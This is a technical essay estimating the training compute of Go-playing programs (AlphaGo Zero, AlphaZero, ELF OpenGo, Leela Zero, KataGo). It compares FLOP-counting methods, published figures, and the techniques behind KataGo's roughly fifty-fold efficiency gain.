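If two networks are of similar size, an equal number of visits per move is fair enough. Otherwise the budget should be in FLOP per move. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, one evaluation takes 3.3×10^10 FLOP with KataGo's 40-block network and 7×10^8 with its 6-block network. The compute for 1,600 visits with the large network is therefore enough for about 76,000 with the small one. Multiplying visits by FLOP per evaluation gives an upper limit, because KataGo reuses stored evaluations and typically saves 20–50% of the work. Equal thinking time is a useful extra test, but the result then depends on the hardware and on how well each program uses it. Wu tested KataGo against ELF both ways.

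Testing at a single search budget gives only one point on a bot's strength curve. More of the curve can be measured by playing the new bot at, say, 1, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 visits against a reference opponent whose settings stay fixed. The smallest budget at which the bot passes the bar should then be reported with its training compute. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports its chess program's final strength across search budgets in this way, along with an estimate of 100 billion search steps for the training run.

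Testing at several settings can also expose a suspicious result. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested programs on a 13×13 board against KataGo at 1, 20 and 200 visits. One program scored at most 2.2% against KataGo with one visit, but 15% (plus or minus 9) against KataGo with 200. KataGo should get harder to beat with more search, so chance or something in the set-up probably distorted the scores.

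Play-time compute should be reported separately, because it is too small to notice in a total that includes training. At its self-play speed of 1,600 visits in 0.4 seconds, AlphaGo Zero would make about 20,000 visits in five seconds. If its 40-block network uses about as much compute per evaluation as KataGo's, this search takes 7×10^14 FLOP per move, or 7×10^16 for its 100 moves in a typical game. It would have to play over four million such games to use as much compute as its training did.

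## Counting the compute of a training run, from AlphaGo Zero to Leela Zero

DeepMind has never published a FLOP figure for AlphaGo Zero, so the usual figure of 3×10^23 is an outside estimate. Tian and colleagues call the program's total compute unknown because the AlphaGo Zero paper omits the number of chips used for self-play. But the paper does give the number of games, the size of the search and the design of the network, which is enough to count the operations to within about a factor of two. The published estimates differ by far more, mainly because they refer to different runs, chips or even programs.

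### Estimating from the hardware

A hardware estimate needs four inputs:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory, the network and each other.

Facebook's ELF OpenGo is a good example because Tian and colleagues give the inputs both for this method and for counting the operations directly. Their main run used 2,000 V100 GPUs for about 16 days to play the games, or 768,000 GPU-hours. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second in half precision, the number format ELF used. At 33% utilisation, the run took 1.1×10^23 FLOP.

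The 33% utilization figure is a convention. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* assumed it for GPUs when nothing more specific was available. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. That range puts ELF's training compute at 1.0 to 1.7×10^23 FLOP.

The number format can affect a compute estimate more than the utilisation does. Epoch AI mentions a medical language model whose developers don't say whether they used the V100's fast half-precision units, so its compute is uncertain by a factor of four.

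Chips can also spend part of their running time on work that is thrown away. ELF's developers first copied AlphaGo Zero's procedure, in which GPUs abandon their unfinished games whenever a new network wins its test match. They then had the GPUs keep playing and switch to the newest network mid-game, as AlphaZero does. This produced over five times as many self-play games on the same hardware. They also trained a small network each way for 12 hours, and the one trained without interruptions beat the other 100–0. A hardware estimate that assumes a fixed utilisation would give both networks the same training compute.

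### Counting the operations

An operation count ignores the chips and multiplies out the work:

$$\text{self-play FLOP} = \text{games} \times \text{moves per game} \times \text{visits per move} \times \text{FLOP per evaluation}$$

Learning and test games come on top. Papers usually report the games and the visits. The FLOP per evaluation follows from the network's design.

AlphaGo Zero's network consists almost entirely of identical convolutional layers. Each layer computes 256 numbers at each of the board's 361 points, and each number is a weighted sum of 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 numbers from the layer before. That makes 361 × 256 × 2,304 = 213 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, so one layer takes 4.26×10^8 FLOP. The network that DeepMind calls 20 blocks deep has 38 of these layers and takes 1.62×10^10 FLOP per evaluation. The 40-block network has 78 and takes 3.32×10^10.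 The first layer and the two heads add about 0.2%. The larger figure agrees with the 3.3×10^10 that *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives for KataGo's 40-block network.

(Epoch AI's guide prints a formula for convolutional layers that leaves out the size of the filter and squares the height and width of the image instead. For a Go board that would give a result 40 times too high, so it is probably a slip.)

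ELF's main run used the 20-block design, 1,600 visits per move and about 20 million games. At 200 moves per game:

$$2.0 \times 10^7 \times 200 \times 1{,}600 \times 1.62 \times 10^{10} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{23}$$

This is within 10% of the hardware estimate, though the inputs are too uncertain to expect such close agreement. Tian and colleagues report that each GPU played roughly one move per second. At that speed, utilisation would be 21%, the total would be 7×10^22 FLOP, and the 16-day run would have averaged only about 140 moves per game. ELF's total is therefore probably between 7×10^22 and 1.1×10^23 FLOP.

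Other comparisons of the two methods give similar results. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI gets 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 from the hardware. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP.) For an automated search for good network designs, it gets 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aims to be right within a factor of two or three. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tried both methods on a few papers and found differences of up to about a factor of two. Epoch AI prefers the operation count when a paper gives enough detail, because it doesn't require a guess at utilisation.

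Estimates based on operation counts can go wrong in several ways. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI and OpenAI count them as two, so their totals are twice as high. Sources often omit the number of moves per game, and some search visits reuse stored evaluations instead of running the network again. Counting only the learning in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, and not the self-play games, gives 6×10^20 FLOP, about 500 times too little.

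### AlphaGo Zero's runs

The table uses the operation count to estimate the compute for both of AlphaGo Zero's training runs, and for the part of the three-day run before AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee. The estimates assume 200 moves per game, 1,600 visits per move and a steady pace of play.

| | First 36 hours of the three-day run | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 2.45 million | 4.9 million | 29 million |
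| Network evaluations | 7.8×10^11 | 1.6×10^12 | 9.3×10^12 |
| FLOP per evaluation | 1.62×10^10 | 1.62×10^10 | 3.32×10^10 |
| Self-play FLOP | 1.3×10^22 | 2.5×10^22 | 3.1×10^23 |
| Test-game FLOP | 7×10^20 | 1.5×10^21 | 1.3×10^22 |
| Learning FLOP | 3×10^19 | 7×10^19 | 6×10^20 |
| Total | 1.3×10^22 | 2.7×10^22 | 3.2×10^23 |

The main guess in this estimate is the average length of a game. The 40-day run's self-play would take 2.3×10^23 FLOP if games averaged 150 moves, and 3.9×10^23 FLOP if they averaged 250.

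The average game length depends a lot on resignation. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero resign clearly lost games to save compute. They switched resignation off in 10% of games to check that it would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned. Games played to the end under Tromp-Taylor rules are long, and the program allowed up to 722 moves. If a resigned game lasts 180 moves and a completed one 350, the average is 197, and without resignation the run would have taken almost 80% more compute.

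The effect of tree reuse is harder to assess. After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the search tree below the move it played and starts the next search from there. If the 1,600 visits are all new, reuse makes the search stronger but doesn't change the compute. If the 1,600 include visits kept from the previous search, reuse could greatly reduce the compute. In the earlier example, where one move received 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, the search after playing that move would need only about 400 new ones. Silver and colleagues write of 1,600 simulations "to select each move", which suggests that all of them are new.

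The larger network's search also had a transposition table, which stores evaluations so that the program can reuse them when different move orders lead to the same position. Wu reduces ELF's compute by 20% to account for this kind of reuse. The same reduction would lower AlphaGo Zero's 40-day total to about 2.6×10^23.

The number of visits per move in the 40-day run is also uncertain. Silver and colleagues report using 1,600 visits per move in self-play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. They don't repeat the number for the larger network, but their chart of its progress still uses 0.4 seconds per move. Because that network is twice as deep, it would manage only about 800 visits in that time. The chart shows test games, so it doesn't settle how many visits self-play used, but if self-play also had a fixed 0.4 seconds per move, the estimate of total compute would fall by half.

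All in all, 3×10^23 is a reasonable figure for the 40-day run, and it is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Which run to use as the baseline

The 40-day run used 12 times as much compute as the three-day run and 24 times as much as the three-day run's first 36 hours. A new bot that took 10^21 FLOP to train used 13 times less compute than those 36 hours, 27 times less than the full three-day run, and 320 times less than the 40-day run. The choice of run affects this ratio more than all the uncertainty about moves, visits and caching combined.

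The 36-hour point is the weakest baseline. The learning curve, based on test games at 0.4 seconds per move, crossed AlphaGo Lee's rating then, but matching AlphaGo Lee is no longer enough to count as superhuman. After three days, the same run beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, which implies a lead of at least 570 Elo points, with 95% confidence. The three-day run is the right comparison for a bot of about that strength. The 40-day run, at 3×10^23 FLOP, is the right comparison only for a bot that can compete with AlphaGo Master, which the three-day version never played in a published match.

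### Published FLOP figures

OpenAI doesn't give a total for AlphaGo Zero, but it reports that training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Multiplying AlexNet's 0.0054–0.0058 petaflop/s-days by 300,000 gives 1,600 to 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.5×10^23 FLOP. This must refer to the 40-day run, since the three-day run comes to only about 300 petaflop/s-days.

That is half the operation count. Self-play with 800 visits would explain the gap, and so would counting each multiplication and addition together as one operation. OpenAI's appendix shows the calculation for about a dozen other systems, but not for this one. A factor of two is within OpenAI's stated margin of error.

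Sevilla and colleagues cite Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3's total is well established at 3.1×10^23, which puts AlphaGo Zero at 2×10^23. Epoch AI's database lists about 3.4×10^23 for AlphaGo Zero. All these figures are for the 40-day run, and the highest is only a little over twice the lowest.

The comparison with GPT-3 also shows how unusual the run was for its time. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the models that set compute records after 2015. The doubling time was about a year when they included AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, but without those two the trend was similar to the faster one of 2010–2015.

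### Published chip-hours

Figures in chip-hours are much more confusing. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, a blog post from March 2018, works out the number of self-play machines from the speed of play. It starts from 4.9 million games of 211 moves, at 0.4 seconds per move, which add up to 414 million seconds of machine time, or 115,000 hours. Fitting that into three days takes 1,595 machines. The post assumes four TPUs per machine, for a total of 6,380 TPUs and about 460,000 TPU-hours.

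Some later comparisons give AlphaGo Zero 464,000 device-hours. This is almost certainly the same estimate plus the 64 GPUs that trained the network, since 6,380 TPUs and 64 GPUs running for 72 hours come to 463,968 device-hours. So it refers to the three-day run, although people often quote it next to the FLOP figure for the 40-day run.

It is also probably about four times too high. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaGo Zero used a machine with four TPUs in its matches, but not that each self-play game had four. The speed alone doesn't show whether a game used one TPU or four. Making 1,600 visits in 0.4 seconds takes 6.5×10^13 FLOP per second. Google's first-generation TPU has a peak of 9.2×10^13 operations per second, so this is 70% of one chip's peak, or 18% of the peak of four.

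AlphaZero's figures give a good estimate of the compute AlphaGo Zero used for self-play. AlphaZero's final paper, published in Science in 2018, reports 140 million Go games in 13 days on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, with 800 visits in about 0.2 seconds per move. That is the same number of visits per second as AlphaGo Zero. At 200 moves per game, finishing those games in 13 days requires about 5,000 games running at once, or one per TPU. If AlphaGo Zero's self-play worked the same way, its three-day run used about 1,600 TPUs and 115,000 TPU-hours.

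The other two well-known figures are for AlphaZero. Wu gives "about 41 TPU-years" for its main Go run, which equals 5,000 TPUs for three days. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper as Wu but gives roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, or 171 TPU-years. That fits the 13-day run in the cited paper, which comes to 1.56 million TPU-hours. The paper's 2017 preprint describes a shorter Go run of 34 hours, or 19 TPU-years. Neither version has a three-day Go run, so Wu's figure is best avoided.

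The next table converts these figures into FLOP, assuming that each TPU performed 6.5×10^13 per second.

| Published figure | What it refers to | Implied FLOP | Operation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 464,000 device-hours | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run, assuming four first-generation TPUs per game | 1.1×10^23 | 2.7×10^22 |
| 41 TPU-years | AlphaZero, three days on 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 8×10^22 | No matching run |
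| 1.5 million TPU-hours | AlphaZero, 13-day run, first-generation TPUs | 3.5×10^23 | 3.6×10^23 |

A TPU-hour can mean about two V100-hours or eight. Tian and colleagues found that one V100 played about half as fast as one of AlphaGo Zero's TPU workers, but in the same appendix they cite an image-recognition benchmark in which one TPU matched eight V100s. The benchmark most likely used a newer TPU board with several chips.

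### Dollar estimates

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* multiplies its TPU-hours by $6.50, Google's rental price at the time, and gets $3.0 million for the three-day run. For the 40-day run, it allows for six times as many games and twice the time per move, and gets $35.4 million.

Both results assume four TPUs per game. With one TPU per game, they fall to about $750,000 and $9 million. The $6.50 price is also inexact, because it was for an hour on a board with four second-generation chips, not on one of the older chips that played the games. Estimating the cost from FLOP gives a similar answer. Such a board had a peak of 180 trillion FLOP per second, so at 33% utilisation the 40-day run would have taken 1.5 million board-hours and cost just under $10 million.

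AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* also gives a figure of about $10 million, but this includes experiments before the final run. One of its inputs is a remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that AlphaGo Zero trained on hardware that cost the company up to $35 million and was also used for other projects. That figure is a purchase price and is unrelated to the $35.4 million rental estimate.

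OpenAI believed in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, and that a single run's share of that cost was much lower. We can learn little about algorithms from these amounts, since rental prices and chips change every year. I would use them only as a rough check on the FLOP count.

### AlphaGo Lee

Training compute is harder to count for AlphaGo Lee than for the other programs, because Silver and colleagues don't give the number of games or search visits. They say it trained over several months, with larger networks and more training steps than AlphaGo Fan. Its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself with search, and the team repeated this process several times.

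The figure of 40,000 device-hours sometimes given for AlphaGo Lee looks like a rounded total for AlphaGo Fan. The 2016 AlphaGo paper describes three training stages on 50 GPUs, which took three weeks, one day and one week, for a total of 34,800 GPU-hours. If each GPU had a peak of 5 trillion FLOP per second and ran at 33% utilisation, that is only 2×10^20 FLOP.

AlphaGo Lee must have taken more compute. Suppose the team generated 10 million games of 200 moves with 100 visits per move. Two networks of AlphaGo Lee's size take about 10^10 FLOP per visit, so the games would add 2×10^21 FLOP. These inputs are invented, and the true total could easily be several times higher or lower.

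If AlphaGo Lee's training compute was anywhere near that figure, AlphaGo Zero needed more to overtake it. This is plausible because AlphaGo Lee first learned from human games and made up for its weaker networks by using 48 TPUs during play. AlphaGo Lee shouldn't serve as the baseline for programs that learn from scratch.

### AlphaZero and the open-source programs

AlphaZero is often described as a large improvement on AlphaGo Zero, and it did train in much less time. According to the 2017 AlphaZero preprint, it passed AlphaGo Lee in eight hours, while AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours. Tian and colleagues instead write that AlphaZero took eight hours to reach the level of the three-day AlphaGo Zero.

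AlphaZero saved little or no compute over AlphaGo Zero. The preprint's run played 21 million games in 34 hours, so it played about 5 million in the first eight hours. At 800 visits per move, those games took roughly 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the same as AlphaGo Zero's first 36 hours. AlphaZero was faster because it had more chips and used them more fully. It also dropped the test games, but these were only about 5% of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

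| Program and run | Hardware for self-play | Duration | Games | Evidence of strength | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 34 hours | 21 million | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 | 4–5×10^22 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 paper | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 13 days | 140 million | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero | 3.6×10^23 |
| ELF OpenGo, main run | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 16 days | 20 million | Won 60% of games against the earlier ELF network that beat professionals 20–0 | 0.7–1.1×10^23 |
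| Leela Zero, up to about ELF's strength | Volunteers' GPUs | More than a year | Volunteers' games, plus some by ELF networks | Later networks beat ELF's final one | Roughly 10^22, without the ELF games |
| Minigo | Varied between runs | Varied | Varied | About level with Leela Zero in early 2019 | No sound total |

The compute estimate for AlphaZero's preprint run ranges from 4.0×10^22, assuming 146 moves per game, to 5.4×10^22, assuming 200. The lower figure is included because 5,000 TPUs at 0.2 seconds per move could have played only about 146 moves per game in 34 hours.

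Sources differ on how long ELF trained. Tian and colleagues give 16 days in their paper and 15 on their project page, while *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) gives two weeks. Wu counts 13–14 days, or 74 GPU-years, because the developers took their final network from 86% of the way through the training steps. Training that network therefore took about 6 to 9×10^22 FLOP.

Facebook could have trained ELF with even less compute than it did. Tian and colleagues say the network was superhuman after nine days. They lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, after every 500,000 steps. They think 250,000 steps at each rate could have given similar strength, which would have halved the compute.

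The evidence for ELF's strength also has a gap. The network that beat four professionals 20–0 was an earlier prototype, and the developers changed its code during training, so nobody can reproduce that run or count its compute properly. We can compare the main run with humans only indirectly, through its games against the prototype. It matched the prototype after about a million training steps, or two thirds of the run.

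The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero. Volunteers donated the GPU time to generate its games, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* describes, so there is no list of chips to multiply by hours. In April 2018, ELF's prototype beat Leela Zero's best network 980–18, a gap of about 700 Elo points. Leela Zero later overtook ELF, after switching to a 40-block network.

The only compute comparison for Leela Zero comes from Wu, who estimated how much self-play compute its networks took in order to compare them with KataGo. KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF's compute and about a tenth of Leela Zero's, so Leela Zero reached a similar strength with about a fifth of ELF's compute. The table's figure of 10^22 is based on this ratio and could be off by a factor of three.

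Wu calls the costs "highly approximate", because some of Leela Zero's data is no longer online. Both sides had the same number of visits in the matches, which favours Leela Zero's larger networks. Leela Zero also trained at various points on games by ELF's stronger networks, after which it was no longer learning purely from scratch, and Wu left out the cost of those networks. Bugs worked against Leela Zero by slowing the first 10–15% of its training.

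Minigo is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. Tian and colleagues judged it to be about as strong as Leela Zero, but its developers trained a series of separate versions with different settings, so a single compute total would mean little. For scale, 10 million games with a 20-block network and 800 visits per move would take 2.6×10^22 FLOP.

### What these totals leave out

Each of these totals covers one successful run. Sevilla and colleagues also count only one run per system in their database, because developers often train a system several times to find good settings but rarely report the extra runs. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) note in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* that the many millions DeepMind clearly spent on computing don't include its failed models or working hours.

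The papers describe some of the uncounted work. Silver and colleagues tuned AlphaGo Zero's search with a network from a preliminary run, then retuned it for the 40-day run with the network from the three-day run. Counting the three-day run as preparation would add 8% to the 40-day total. The preliminary run and the tuning games would add more, but the team doesn't give the size of either.

Besides the prototype, ELF's developers mention an extension of the main run to 2 million steps, which barely helped, and shorter runs to choose a constant in the search formula. They tried three values of that constant for up to 500,000 steps each. If those runs used full-size networks and generated games at the usual rate, they used as much compute as the entire main run. The team also accidentally gave the policy head's errors only 1/362 of their proper weight, and the resulting bot got stuck at around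 amateur dan level.

A total that included all this would probably be at least twice as high for a first attempt like AlphaGo Zero, though that is a guess. The final run's compute is still the better measure of algorithmic progress, because it is what someone who already knows the method would need.

Counting only the training run makes later programs look slightly more efficient than they were, because it leaves out the compute used to find good settings. ELF trained its weights from scratch, but it took two settings, 1,600 visits and a store of 500,000 recent games, directly from AlphaGo Zero's paper and didn't have to search for them.

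## How KataGo cut the cost about fifty-fold

In June 2019, an open-source program called KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on no more than 28 GPUs. Facebook had used 2,000 GPUs to train ELF. KataGo's developer, David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, estimates that KataGo needed about one-fiftieth of the computation.

KataGo runs the same basic self-play loop as AlphaGo Zero, but Wu made many improvements to it rather than one large one. The best of those he tested separately saves about 40% of the compute.

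### The 19-day run

KataGo trained for a week in February 2019 on up to 35 V100 GPUs. Wu then fixed bugs, improved the settings and started again from random weights. The new run passed the old one after three and a half days, according to the KataGo project's history of its runs. It played 4.2 million games and averaged about 27 GPUs over 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, compared with about 74 GPU-years for ELF's final network.

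KataGo's network started small and grew three times. In the table, "channels" means how many numbers each layer computes at every point of the board. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks at 1,200 visits per move, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful.

| Blocks × channels | Days in use | Share of training positions | Compute per evaluation, relative to the final size | Elo at the end of the stage |
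|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 0–0.75 | 10% | 4% | −1,146 |
| 10 × 128 | 0.75–1.75 | 13% | 12.5% | −476 |
| 15 × 192 | 1.75–7.5 | 35% | 42% | 327 |
| 20 × 256 | 7.5–19 | 42% | 100% | 908 |

Wu tested the final network in three 400-game matches against ELF, with one V100 and ELF's own search engine. KataGo won 239 games when both sides searched 1,600 playouts per move, 246 at nine seconds per move, and 254 at 7.5 seconds, a lead of 69 to 96 Elo points, give or take 36. A bot needs 220 wins in 400 games to count as stronger than its opponent, and KataGo exceeded that in all three matches. The two final networks are about the same size, so equal playouts are a fair test, and KataGo kept its lead with a bigger search in the timed matches.

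### The run's FLOP

With the same peak speed per V100 and the same 33% utilisation as for ELF, the 513 GPU-days come to

$$513 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 0.33 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

With utilisation anywhere from 30% to 50%, the total is 1.7 to 2.8×10^21.

The utilisation is a guess, so an operation count is a useful check. KataGo ran a full search on a quarter of its turns and saved only those positions for training. On the other turns it ran a much smaller search. Each saved position took one full search and three small ones, or 900 visits in the first two days and 1,600 after that. The run saved 241 million positions. Allowing for the smaller earlier networks, the searches took as much compute as 220 billion evaluations of the final network, or 3.6×10^21 FLOP.

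But this figure is an upper bound, since reaching it would have required every GPU to run at about 65% of its peak, including the few that weren't playing games. KataGo also reuses stored evaluations, so many visits don't need a new one. Wu counted the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations by the final network in roughly the first two days, whereas the method above gives 4.4 billion for the first 1.75 days. If the same proportion held throughout, the run took about 2×10^21 FLOP. Training the network on the positions adds only 2% or 3%.

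So 2×10^21 is a reasonable round figure. Compared with the 6 to 9×10^22 FLOP for ELF's final network, the saving is 30- to 45-fold. That is a little below Wu's 50, but the uncertainty in either total could explain the difference. (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* credits KataGo with an improvement of "several orders of magnitude" over ELF and similar work. That paper cites the same 513 GPU-days, which support less than two.)

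### When KataGo became superhuman

KataGo never played a formal match against professionals during this run, so the date it became superhuman has to come from comparisons with other bots. The project's history describes the February run as reaching "just barely superhuman" strength at best. By that estimate, the June run would have become superhuman on day three or four. In his table for the February run, Wu more cautiously rates its last network as a strong professional or better.

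The chain of ratings used earlier for KataGo's search budgets suggests that KataGo passed the best human slightly later. In that chain, its final 2019 network has a rating of about 4,400 with 80,000 visits per move. The network at day 7.5 was 581 points weaker, at about 3,810, which is just below the 3,845 of the best human at the time. Ratings from games within one run tend to exaggerate gaps, so the day-7.5 network may have been closer in strength to the final one, and KataGo may have passed the best human earlier than these ratings suggest.

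KataGo with a large search probably became superhuman around the end of its first week of training, after roughly 6×10^20 FLOP. With only 1,600 visits per move, the same chain of rating comparisons places even the final network below the best human.

### Varying the number of visits per move

The policy head and the value head need different kinds of data. The value head gets only one result per game to learn from, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy head learns from the difference between the search's choice and its own initial prediction. A small search rarely departs from that prediction, so the policy head learns little from it. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 visits on every move, which produced good policy targets but meant that each game took a lot of compute.

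Wu's solution, playout cap randomisation, mixes two sizes of search within each game. On a random quarter of turns, KataGo searches until its tree has 1,000 nodes and saves the position for training. On the other turns, it stops at 200 nodes. (For the first two days, the limits were 600 and 100.) The small searches leave out the random noise that encourages exploration, because they are used only to play decent moves and finish the game.

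The average turn then uses 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 200 = 400 visits, so KataGo can play 2.5 times as many games for the same compute as it would with 1,000 visits on every turn. Full searches still take 62.5% of the compute, so the policy head trains on just over a third fewer positions, while the value head trains on 2.5 times as many games.

### Forced playouts and pruning

The noise that self-play programs add at the root of the search has two drawbacks. A good move that the noise promotes may look bad at first, in which case the search drops it after one or two visits, too few to show that it is good. Most of the promoted moves are bad, and AlphaGo Zero's network learns to copy the visits wasted on them because its policy target is the visit counts.

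KataGo deals with the first drawback by guaranteeing a minimum number of visits to any move at the root that has received at least one:

$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2 \, P(a) \sum_b N(b)}$$

P(a) is the move's probability with the noise included, and the sum is the number of visits so far. A move with a 5% probability gets at least seven or eight visits out of 600. Wu says the forced visits take up no more than a few percent of the search.

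After the search, KataGo removes the forced visits that turned out to be unjustified. It subtracts forced visits one at a time from every move except the most-visited one. Each subtraction raises the move's search score, because fewer visits mean a larger exploration bonus. KataGo stops before that score reaches the most-visited move's score, because at that point the search would have chosen the move without being forced. It also deletes any move left with a single visit.

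As an invented example, suppose the favourite has a score of 0.23 after a 600-visit search, and a noise move with a probability of 5% got eight visits. If the noise move's average value is −0.5, its score stays below 0.23 even after its visits are cut to one, so it is removed from the training target. If its average value is −0.1, it keeps four visits. The network therefore learns about moves that exploration showed to be worth considering, without learning to imitate the exploration.

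### Global pooling

A convolutional layer computes each point's numbers from that point and nearby points, so information spreads across the board slowly. In KataGo's smallest network, the first layer reaches two points in each direction and each of the 12 layers in the blocks adds one more, for a total of 14. Opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart, so these convolutions alone can't carry information all the way across. A deeper network's convolutions can, but this takes up capacity in many layers that could be used for other computation.

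Some tactics in Go depend on the whole board. In a ko, the players could take turns capturing each other's stone forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. A player who wants to retake must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The player with more threats often wins the ko, and those threats can be anywhere on the board.

Global pooling lets the network directly use some information from the whole board at every point. At two or three places in the network, and again in the policy head, KataGo takes some of the channels and calculates each one's average and maximum over the entire board. It also includes a version of the average scaled by board size, since it trains on boards from 9×9 to 19×19. A small layer turns these summaries into adjustments, which the network adds to its other channels at every point. Wu suggests that this also helps with style, since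 strong players choose simple moves when ahead and complicated ones when behind.

### Predicting the opponent's reply

A full search takes hundreds of evaluations and gives the policy head one training target. KataGo gets more from each search by training the policy head to also predict the opponent's move on the next turn. Errors in this second prediction count only 15% as much as errors in the first. KataGo never uses the second prediction in play, but learning to make it improves the layers that both predictions share. Facebook's earlier bot Darkforest had used the idea to learn from human games, and Wu believes KataGo was the first program to use it in AlphaZero-style self-play.

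### Predicting ownership and the score

KataGo trains its network to predict the winner, the final score, and whether each of the 361 points belongs to Black, White or neither at the end of the game. Ownership of the points determines the score, which determines the winner, so a finished game contains much more information than who won.

If Black loses a game because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was misjudged, and the network needs many similar games to learn this. When the network is also trained to predict who will own each point, the error shows up at the points in that corner, and the correction applies there.

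These targets require finished games, so KataGo doesn't resign during self-play. Once the losing side's chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, the February version searches less, which saves most of the compute needed to finish the game. It also gives those positions less weight in training.

### Go-specific inputs

Besides the stones and the recent history, KataGo's network gets some facts that ordinary code can calculate. These inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties, which are the empty points next to a group that the opponent must fill to capture it. They also mark areas that one player provably owns, even if the opponent could move any number of times in a row, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder.

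A ladder is a chase in which one side threatens capture on every move and the other extends by one stone, usually in a zigzag across the board. A beginner can follow one because nearly every move is forced, but a network has to recognise the outcome dozens of moves ahead. Tian and colleagues found that ELF learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. KataGo doesn't need to learn to read ladders from self-play games.

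Wu also added two small rules that end finished games sooner. One stops players from moving in settled territory after a series of passes, and the other slightly favours passing when it doesn't affect the score.

### Growing the network

KataGo starts training with a small network, because early play is almost random and a large network would use more compute per move without playing usefully better. This first network has 6 blocks and takes 4% as much compute per evaluation as the final one. While it plays the games, the next larger network trains on the same data and takes over self-play once it becomes stronger. Leela Zero had also enlarged its network during training, but ELF used 20 blocks from the start.

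If KataGo had generated the same positions with the 20-block network throughout, self-play would have taken about 1.5 times as much compute. The true saving may be smaller, since a large network might have learned more from each position.

### What the ablations measured

To measure each technique's effect, Wu ran ablations, which are training runs with one component removed. Each lasted about two days and otherwise had the same settings as the main run. He then rated networks from all the runs using about 147,000 games between them.

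| Removed technique | Elo after 2.5 billion evaluations | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | – |
| Varying the visits per move | 1,242 | 1.37× |
| Forced playouts and pruning | 1,276 | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1,168 | 1.55× |

The slowdown is the ratio of the compute that two runs needed to reach the same rating. The run without the ownership and score targets reached 1,139 after 2.5 billion evaluations, and the main run got there after 1.5 billion, so learning without those targets took 1.65 times as much compute. To test the number of visits per move, Wu tried fixed searches of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts, and the table shows the best of them.

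The six factors multiply to 9.1, but that is the techniques' combined effect only if their individual effects don't overlap at all, which is unlikely. Nobody trained KataGo with all six removed, so the combined effect wasn't measured directly.

A bigger problem is that the ablations stopped early. Two days is a tenth of the main run's time, but 2.5 billion evaluations is only 2% or 3% of its self-play compute because the networks were still small. Wu warns that the factors would probably be quite different over a full run. Global pooling, forced playouts and the reply target made little difference at first, and their benefit was still growing when the tests ended, so the table may understate their gains.

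Some evidence also suggests that KataGo's saving shrinks as play gets stronger. In the February run, KataGo used about 80 times less self-play compute than Leela Zero to reach strong club level. The factor was about 35 at top amateur level and 5 at strong professional level. Bugs early in Leela Zero's training explain part of this decline, but a saving at amateur level still need not hold at superhuman level.

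### From nine to fifty

The ablations leave a factor of 5.5 unexplained, but comparing KataGo's run directly with ELF's can account for most of the fifty-fold difference. ELF played 17 million games before its final network, four times as many as KataGo. It used 1,600 visits per move, while KataGo averaged about 360, which gives another factor of 4.4. KataGo's smaller early networks contribute a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these come to about 25, after allowing for KataGo's slightly longer games. Reused evaluations and shortened searches can account for most of the remaining factor of two.

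The ablations don't measure several of these savings. Every ablation run used a network that grew during training, so the factor of 9.1 excludes the saving from growing the network, which is a further factor of up to 1.5.

ELF's developers think a faster learning-rate schedule would have halved its training compute. KataGo's reduction relative to ELF would then have been about 25-fold instead of fifty-fold.

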